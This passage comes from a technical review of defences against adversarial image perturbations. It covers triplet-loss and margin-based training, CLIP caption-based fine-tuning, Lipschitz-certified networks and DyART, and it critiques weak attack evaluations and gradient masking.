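The defence looks nearly perfect against the label attack, but that attack is harder because it has to rank one identity above thousands of others, while a feature attack only has to get within the threshold. The feature attack has the right objective but is short. At the larger budget it takes about 12 steps of 1/255 from a fixed start, barely more than it needs to reach the edge of the budget. A longer attack with random restarts would probably raise the hit rates.

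A separate experiment on MNIST digits, where the network's class scores decide the answer, also shows mild signs of gradient masking. At ε = 0.3, a network trained with MTER kept 98.7% accuracy under the iterative attack BIM but 96.8% under a one-step attack. BIM perturbations transferred from other networks reduced accuracy to 97.3%, so they also did more damage than BIM applied directly.

### Attacked images as anchors in a classifier

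Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, used the triplet loss in an ordinary classifier after finding that attacks moved images' feature vectors into the middle of the wrong class. Their method, triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), takes the attacked image as the anchor, a random clean image of the same class as the positive, and the nearest clean image of another class as the negative. To save time, it searches for the negative only within a batch of training images.

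The loss acts on the network's second-to-last layer, alongside cross-entropy on the attacked image. The training attack raises only the cross-entropy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps with 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
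| TLA, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| TLA, nearest negative | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

Against the attack with restarts, choosing the nearest negative gains 4.48 points over choosing a random one, and the random version is hardly better than plain adversarial training. But the two versions differ by only 1.03 points under a C&W attack and 0.46 under the momentum attack, so the evidence for nearest negatives comes mostly from the attack with restarts.

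Mao and colleagues also varied how many images they searched to find each negative. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.71% with 250 images, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000. They concluded that very hard negatives do harm, but differences of about a point between single training runs are weak evidence that accuracy peaks near 1,000.

Their attacks targeted cross-entropy, which is reasonable for a classifier that predicts from its logits. They also classified images by a vote among the 50 nearest training images, and accuracy on attacked images was then 51.74% with TLA and 47.46% with adversarial training. None of the attacks in that test targeted the distances to those neighbours, so both figures may be too high. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes adding a similar triplet term to existing defences.

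### Stylized Adversarial Training

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, made the attack itself depend on a rival image. For each training image, they pick a random target from another class. A single step the size of the budget then pushes the image towards the target's label, its features and its style, meaning the correlations between features that capture texture. The network trains on cross-entropy plus

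max(0, ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ − ‖F(x) − F(x_t)‖ + m)

where F gives the features, x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and x_t the target. The loss pulls the clean and attacked images together and pushes the clean image away from the target. (The abstract describes the second distance as running from the attacked image to the target, which doesn't match the equation.)

Changing the anchor changes what the loss guarantees. Suppose the clean image and the target are 1.0 apart and the margin m is 0.2. The loss is zero even if the attack moves the features 0.8 of the way to the target, which leaves the attacked image four times closer to the target than to the clean image. MTER would penalise this because it compares the attacked image's distance to the clean image with its distance to the target.

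Naseer and colleagues reported very high robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their wide network scored 93.3% on clean images, 80.7% under 20 steps of PGD and 71.8% under 100 steps of C&W. Both attacks targeted the classifier's output, which does decide the class, but neither targeted distances between features.

These scores are hard to believe. The PGD figure is higher than the best AutoAttack score on RobustBench, even though the network used one-step training and no extra images. The network was also trained with label smoothing, and Naseer and colleagues later combined one-step training with smoothing in Mask-AT, their deliberately fake defence.

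The paper reports checks for gradient masking and presents the results as reassuring, but one of them suggests masking. Momentum attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 81.6%, slightly lower than the 82.8% under the direct momentum attack. The paper gives no AutoAttack result, and a targeted attack on the logits would be the natural next test.

### Hard negatives and collapsed embeddings

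Classifiers trained with a triplet term can still learn from cross-entropy if that term fails. Image retrieval systems often train on the triplet loss alone, so the choice of negatives can determine whether training works at all. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) tried the most direct form of adversarial training, in which the attacker maximises the triplet loss, and found that training always diverged.

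The usual failure is collapse, in which the network gives every image nearly the same embedding. With a typical margin m of 0.2, the triplet loss is 0.7 if attacks keep putting the negative closer than the positive by 0.5. Shrinking every distance to zero lowers the loss to m, although the network can no longer tell images apart.

Very hard negatives can cause collapse even without an attacker. *Hardness-Aware Deep Metric Learning* (2019) explains that distances between embeddings are not very informative early in training, so the negatives that look hardest can mislead training.

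One remedy is to limit the attack. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) pulls the positive and negative examples together and then trains the network to separate them, so the loss need not rise far above the margin m. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) perturbs only one member of each pair or triplet.

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, control a triplet's difficulty directly. They define its hardness as d(a, p) − d(a, n), and perturb all three images to raise it to a chosen level. On a dataset of 200 bird species, they started from random triplets and took the target hardness from other, unperturbed triplets. Training worked when those other triplets were semihard, meaning that the negative is farther than the positive but by less than the margin m, and it collapsed with every harder choice.

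Even the successful version lowered recall on clean images, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour is a correct match, from 53.9% to 27.0%. A better scheme samples harder clean triplets and raises the target hardness from −m towards zero as the loss falls. With an extra term that keeps images of the same class in order, its clean recall was 34.9%. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their advantage in clean recall comes from the sampling.

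Their test attacks target embedding distances and the rankings based on them. One attack moves a query towards its nearest wrong neighbour, which reduces recall to 27.3% for the defended network and 14.1% for an undefended one. Another moves the query as far as possible from its original position, which reduces recall to 17.9% and zero respectively.

The robustness score used to summarise such attacks can be badly misleading. Fixing the target hardness at zero made the network collapse to 0.8% recall, yet it scored 29.7, slightly above the 29.6 of a working network with 38.4% recall. A collapsed network is hard to attack in some respects because its embeddings barely move.

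Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, criticised the score for ignoring how well a network did before the attack, and replaced it with one that measures the change in performance. They also argued that perturbing all three images at once weakens the attack by dividing it among them. Their method perturbs the anchor in one batch and the other two images in the next, and stops when a warning measure suggests that collapse is near.

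On the bird images, clean recall stayed at 34.9% and the new score rose from 47.2% to 51.6%. But the network kept only 64.8% of its recall under the attack towards the nearest wrong neighbour, compared with 78.2% for Zhou and Patel's network. There was a similar loss on a dataset of cars and a small gain on one of online products. So the higher average hides a weakness to nearest-neighbour attacks on two of the three datasets.

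### Captions as rivals

In image–text matching, the candidates are captions. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes the standard example, CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million image–text pairs. One encoder embeds the image, another embeds the captions, and the match is the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. To classify a photograph, a user supplies captions such as "This is a photo of a cat". Because the captions can name any class, CLIP can classify a dataset's images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification.

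Mao and other researchers proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images with the loss

L = −log [ exp(cos(z′, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z′, t_k)/τ) ]

Here z′ is the embedding of the attacked image, t_y is the embedding of the correct caption, and t_k runs over the embeddings of all the captions. The temperature τ magnifies small differences, so if τ is 0.01, a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity becomes a logit margin of 2. The attack increases this same loss, so it targets the similarities that decide the match. The caption embeddings act much like fixed class centres, except that those of related captions start close together. TeCoA requires no explicit margin between them.

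*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares TeCoA with two alternatives, PMG-AFT and FARE. PMG-AFT adds loss terms that keep the model close to the original CLIP. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no rival captions. It trains the model to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. For the comparison, all three methods fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10.

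| Fine-tuning | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.08% | 0.00% |
| FARE | 78.46% | 5.47% |
| TeCoA | 65.15% | 11.83% |
| PMG-AFT | 71.45% | 15.79% |

Training against rival captions is associated here with higher robustness and lower clean accuracy. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the same trade-off for its text-guided method, which scores 23.84 points higher than FARE under attack and 3.41 points lower on clean images.

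### An explicit margin between captions

In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024; published version 2026) added an explicit margin for confusable captions. (They are not the team behind the margin decomposition attack.) They attacked a TeCoA model and measured how far the cosine similarity of the highest-scoring wrong caption exceeded that of the correct one. The more similar the two captions were, the smaller this gap was (correlation −0.685). They took this as a reason to require more separation between similar classes.

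The measurement is weak evidence for that conclusion. A small lead for the wrong caption is closer to a correct answer than a large lead is, and geometry alone would produce the pattern. For unit-length embeddings, the lead can't exceed the distance between the two captions, which is 1.0 if their cosine similarity is 0.5 but only about 0.45 if it is 0.9.

The printed loss also has the opposite of its intended effect, because it requires the smallest margin over the most confusable captions. It subtracts m · cos(t_y, t_k) from the score of each caption that the clean image resembles closely enough. The right caption has a cosine of 1 with itself, so its score normally drops by the full m, and its required lead over a confusable caption is m(1 − cos(t_y, t_k)). With m = 0.1, that lead is 0.01 for a caption with a cosine of 0.9 and 0.04 for one with a cosine of 0.6. Nothing is subtracted for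 captions that don't resemble the image closely enough, so the right caption must outscore them by the full 0.1. The implemented loss may not have this problem if the code differs from the equations.

TIMA's second part spreads the captions' embeddings apart while limiting changes to the model's predictions on clean images. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets under PGD attacks on the image–text similarities. All the defended models were trained at ε = 1/255.

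| Fine-tuning | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.76% | 8.37% | 6.57% |
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| PMG-AFT | 56.23% | 29.89% | 5.43% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

TIMA leads the defended models in every column, and its lead is largest at the larger budget. But the first row shows that the attack was weak. Undefended CLIP kept 31.43% accuracy on STL-10, a set of everyday objects, at ε = 8/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* measured 0.04% on the same dataset with half that budget, and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 0.0% for a related CLIP model on all eight of its datasets at 4/255. An attack with too few steps, or steps that were too small, would explain the difference. For example, TIMA's training attack takes two steps of 1/255, too little to use up a budget of 8/255.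 TIMA's 13-point lead over TeCoA at 8/255 needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

### Weighting uncertain images

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, penalise wrong captions less directly. They add the term

KL(p′ ‖ p₀) · (1 − p′_y)

where p′ holds the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the attacked image and p₀ the original CLIP's for the clean one. As in MART, the weight is largest for images that the model gets wrong, although MART takes its weight from the clean image. The order inside the divergence makes the penalty heavy when an attack raises a caption that the original CLIP considered unlikely.

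The penalty gives much less protection against look-alikes. Suppose the original output is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the right caption first and a look-alike second. An attack that produces (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) incurs a penalty of 0.06, while one that produces (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) incurs 0.55, so the penalty for matching the look-alike is almost nine times smaller. Cross-entropy, which stays in the loss, is the same for both outputs.

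A further term keeps the attacked image's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the same attacked image. The original encoder has no defence, so this could pull the model towards a corrupted embedding if the attack transfers. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report better average robustness than PMG-AFT and the text-guided attention method under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. Under PGD and C&W, they claim an improvement only over PMG-AFT. All these attacks target the image–text similarities.

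### How far the attacks on CLIP go

Work on CLIP often uses a weaker version of AutoAttack than RobustBench does. *Robust CLIP* and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* both run only two PGD variants, one on cross-entropy and one on the difference of logits ratio. The second paper cites the computation required as its reason. This shortened test leaves out Square Attack and the targeted attacks, which aim at one wrong class at a time. The targeted attacks exposed the largest gap in MART, and an attacker has many more targets to try when a model chooses among hundreds of captions.

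In image–text retrieval, an attacker may be able to change the text as well as the image. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests fine-tuned models with BERT-Attack, which replaces words, Sep-Attack, which perturbs image and text separately, and Co-Attack, which coordinates the two. TeCoA scores lowest under Sep-Attack on every retrieval measure. On the first measure listed, it scores 10.50, compared with 27.80 under Co-Attack. A coordinated attacker with the same budget could always use the separate attack instead, so the Co-Attack scores probably overstate how well TeCoA resists a capable attacker.

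## From a margin between scores to a guaranteed distance

Better attacks lowered the measured robustness of most defences that widen a logit margin. But a designer who knows how fast the logits can change as the pixels change can use a logit margin to prove robustness.

### When a margin protects an input

Suppose that moving the input by any Euclidean distance moves the vector of logits by at most L times that distance. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Let m be the logit margin on an image that the network classifies correctly, and let δ be the attacker's perturbation.

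1. To change the answer, the attacker must close a gap of at least m. If the right logit falls by a and a rival's logit rises by b, then a + b ≥ m.
2. These two changes are part of the movement of the whole vector, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖.
3. For any two numbers, a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²).
4. Putting these together, m ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least m/(√2·L).

With m = 4 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius is 4/14.14, or 0.283, and any shorter perturbation leaves the answer unchanged. The most efficient attack possible with these values would lower the right logit by 2 and raise the rival's by 2.

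Doubling every logit raises m to 8 and L to 20, which leaves the radius at 0.283. A regulariser that rewards only a larger logit margin can therefore increase that margin without adding robustness. The network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss had logit margins of about 200, yet the C&W attack fooled it with changes that averaged 0.17 in length. If both measurements describe similar networks, L was at least about 800.

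Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

The same argument works for probabilities, but less well. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so probabilities change at most half as fast as logits. But a probability margin can't exceed 1, so with L = 10 it can't guarantee a radius above 0.141, which is half the radius guaranteed by a logit margin of 4.

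### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the guarantee above in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and turned it into a training method. The trainer chooses a radius ε and adds √2·L·ε to every wrong logit before computing the usual loss. With L = 10 and ε = 0.283, each wrong logit rises by about 4, so for an image with a margin of 4, the correct class ties with the highest-scoring wrong class.

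Scaling up the logits can't turn a shortfall into a surplus, because doubling them doubles both the margin and the head start. The network has to increase its margin relative to L. If ε is very large, the best it can do is give the same output for every image, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

The method needs a value for L, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network, so Tsuzuku and colleagues compute an upper bound from the layers. They multiply the constants of two layers when one feeds the other, and add the constants of two branches when the network sums their outputs. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. They estimate this by passing a vector through the layer repeatedly, which takes about as much computation as one extra image per batch. They also account for batch normalisation, a rescaling step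 that earlier methods left out, even though it could cancel the limits those methods placed on the weights.

The multiplication rule overestimates how much a network can stretch its input when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer triples a vector's first coordinate and the next triples its second. Each has a constant of 3, so the rule gives 9, but together they never stretch a vector by more than a factor of 3. Training with the bound of 9 would therefore require a margin three times larger than the radius needs. Since larger logits don't help, the network has to become flatter than necessary, and it loses some of its ability to tell similar classes apart.

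On a small network for 28 × 28 images, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their upper bound on the network's slope with the steepest slope they could find. The bound was 39.9 times larger for an ordinary network but only 1.42 times larger after Lipschitz-margin training, because training had lowered the bound itself. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. An actual attack on the ordinary network needed a median distance of 0.97.

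Clean accuracy fell further on a 16-layer wide network trained on SVHN, the house-number dataset, from 98.31% to 96.38%, while accuracy under a C&W attack of length 0.5 rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. Yet the method could guarantee a radius of only about 0.029 for half the images, though more than half withstood an attack some 17 times as long. The attack ran for 100 steps without restarts and may have missed closer adversarial examples, but a loose bound probably explains much of the gap. With a slightly altered architecture and a requested radius of 0.1, the median guarantee rose above 0.08 and clean accuracy dropped to 86%.

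### What certified networks reach now

Designers have since tightened the bound by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Most use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying the layers' constants overestimates the network's constant very little. A guaranteed radius of 36/255 (0.141) then requires a logit margin of 0.2.

The training losses have also changed. Brau and colleagues describe EMMA, a loss that adjusts the required margin to whichever wrong class is close on each image, instead of requiring the full margin from every wrong class. Another loss, logit annealing, stops rewarding images whose margin is already large enough.

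*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results of this kind. Its network, trained with EMMA, replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features and keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of two earlier networks, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it can guarantee the same prediction within the stated Euclidean radius.

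| Dataset and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million weights, synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
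| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 512 million weights, synthetic images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt does better on clean images but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse results to robust overfitting. AOL does worse on clean images but better at large radii, and it still has the best score at 108/255 among the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

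On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reaches 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 22.4%, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The earlier network that Hu and colleagues list at that radius reached 14.2%.

These scores can't be compared with the 75% that the best CIFAR-10 defences keep under AutoAttack, even though the numbers are close. AutoAttack's usual budget allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A guaranteed radius of 108/255, or 0.42, covers an attacker who changes every colour value only if each change is at most about 2/255. However, a certified score is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

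Randomised smoothing, which other researchers have adapted to graph matching, is the main alternative. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names it and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. The mathematics is closely related. If the two most likely classes win shares p_A and p_B of the noisy votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is

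(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is again a margin divided by a limit on how fast it can shrink. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network per image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, though the usual error rate is below 0.1%.

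Lipschitz guarantees have weak points. The usual way of estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check of the software for GloRo, a certified training method. The check exposed flaws that let a model certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method can't be applied directly to models such as CLIP.

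### Estimating the input margin

A designer who can do without a guarantee can replace the worst-case constant L with the slope at the image itself. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance to the boundary with wrong class i by the same linear approximation as the early case for label smoothing. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is

d_i = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖₁

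The loss is max(0, γ − d_i), summed over the wrong classes or taken for the worst one, so it penalises estimated distances below γ. Elsayed and colleagues also apply it to distances between the features in hidden layers.

Doubling the logits leaves d_i unchanged, so the formula avoids the scaling problem, but training partly brings it back. Differentiating the denominator with respect to the weights takes a lot of memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant during each update. The gradient therefore accounts for a larger logit margin but not for the steeper slope that may come with it. Recomputing the slope at the next step may erase the apparent gain, but the loss never directly trains the network to be flatter. Elsayed and colleagues found that differentiating the denominator fully made little difference to accuracy on MNIST.

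The tests used FGSM and its iterative version, and were weak even by the standards of 2018. On ImageNet, accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was about 14 points against attacks transferred from an ordinary network.

Dynamics-aware robust training, or DyART, addresses both approximations. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the observation that moving the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. They want training to favour the images that are closest to the boundary. For a correctly classified image at distance R, the loss is

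(1/α) · exp(−αR) if R < γ, and 0 otherwise

DyART finds R by searching for the nearest boundary point with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, one of the four parts of AutoAttack. Like MMA training, which also targets the input margin, it uses a smoothed boundary, defined by

z_y = (1/β) · log Σ_{j≠y} exp(β z_j)

MMA training in effect uses β = 1. With nine equally likely wrong classes, β = 5 cuts the logit margin remaining at the smoothed boundary from 2.20 to 0.44. DyART also has an exact formula for how R changes with the weights, so it doesn't have to treat any part of the distance as constant.

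Xu and colleagues compared one DyART update with one adversarial training update on the same model and batch. Among images less than 8/255 from the decision boundary, fewer ended up closer to it after the DyART update.

### Which parts of DyART matter

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out by adding DyART's components to the simpler loss. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and simplified Elsayed and colleagues' loss to consider only the strongest rival at the input layer. They left out the ten million synthetic images and the weight averaging that Xu and colleagues used. "Burn-in" is a period of ordinary training before the margin loss starts, and λ is the weight of that loss. The table shows each method's best version under AutoAttack's PGD variant on cross-entropy, at ε = 8/255.

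| Training | Clean | PGD variant | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With boundary search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With boundary search and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
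| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The simple loss with its best additions beats DyART by almost 16 points under PGD but has essentially no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss increase robustness, but the table doesn't support that, because the gains exist only under the weaker attack. Inflated logits are a likely cause, since each update rewards a larger logit margin and λ = 1,000 makes that reward forty times stronger. Brooks and colleagues didn't report the logits, so this is a guess.

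They also credit the exponential shape of the loss for the jump to 49.26%, but at λ = 25 the shape made no improvement. Between the boundary and the cut-off, it hardly differs from a straight line. With α = 3 and γ = 16/255, an image on the boundary gets only 1.2 times the push of an image just inside the cut-off. They don't report results for the original loss with λ = 1,000, the control that would settle whether the shape caused the jump.

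Their best-supported idea is that DyART's robustness comes from the exact formula for how distances change with the weights. Every version without it scored practically zero. But they never added the formula to the simple loss alone, so it might work only with the other parts. The formula also isn't enough to ensure robustness, since the DyART network they selected for clean accuracy scored 84.89% on clean images, 18.77% under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. They also didn't compare DyART with an adversarially trained VGG-16, so we can't tell from the 33.24% whether DyART beats the standard method.

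### The smallest margin and the average one

DyART prioritises the smallest input margins. Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that raising the smallest margin in the training set can lower the average margin and leave most images easier to attack.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One class has nine points at (4, 0) and one at (0.2, 1), and the other class is its reflection through the origin. The boundary is a straight line through the origin. A vertical boundary gives the nine points a margin of 4 and the stray point a margin of 0.2, for an average of 3.62. Turning the line by about 75 degrees raises the minimum margin to 1.02, the highest possible, but every point then has that margin, so the average also falls to 1.02.

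Wu and Yu rely on an earlier theorem for their main case. If a straight boundary can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent on a loss such as cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary with the largest minimum margin. They trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The minimum margin kept rising as predicted, but the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and continued to fall after training error reached zero. The same happened on test images, so they rule out overfitting as the cause.

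They saw the same pattern in three kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, but the evidence there is weaker. They had to estimate the distances from slopes at random nearby points, and their average counts a misclassified image's distance from the boundary as positive, so correcting a badly wrong answer can lower the average. They acknowledge that the two margins don't always conflict, for instance when the data is highly symmetrical.

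Robust accuracy depends on how many margins exceed the attacker's budget, which neither number measures. In the two-dimensional example, the vertical boundary protects nine in ten points against perturbations of either 0.5 or 2. The turned boundary protects every point at 0.5 and none at 2. Enlarging a margin that already exceeds the budget doesn't improve robust accuracy, which is a reason to stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, as DyART does with γ.

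Wu and Yu's regulariser rewards the average margin in feature space, up to a cap, and adds a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal. After ordinary training, a simple fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had 9.95% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.4. Most of the improvement came from the orthogonality penalty, which limits how fast the scores can change. It raised accuracy to 32.62% on its own, and adding the margin term raised it to 35.67%.

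Their MNIST results for a convolutional network are harder to trust. With the full regulariser, accuracy fell only from 97.90% to 97.33% as the attack budget grew from 0.5 to 2.0. At the largest budget, the ordinary network still had 87.52% accuracy, while the network with only the orthogonality penalty had 26.96%. PGD probably got stuck on the fully regularised and ordinary networks, and the orthogonality-only network may just have been the easiest to attack effectively.
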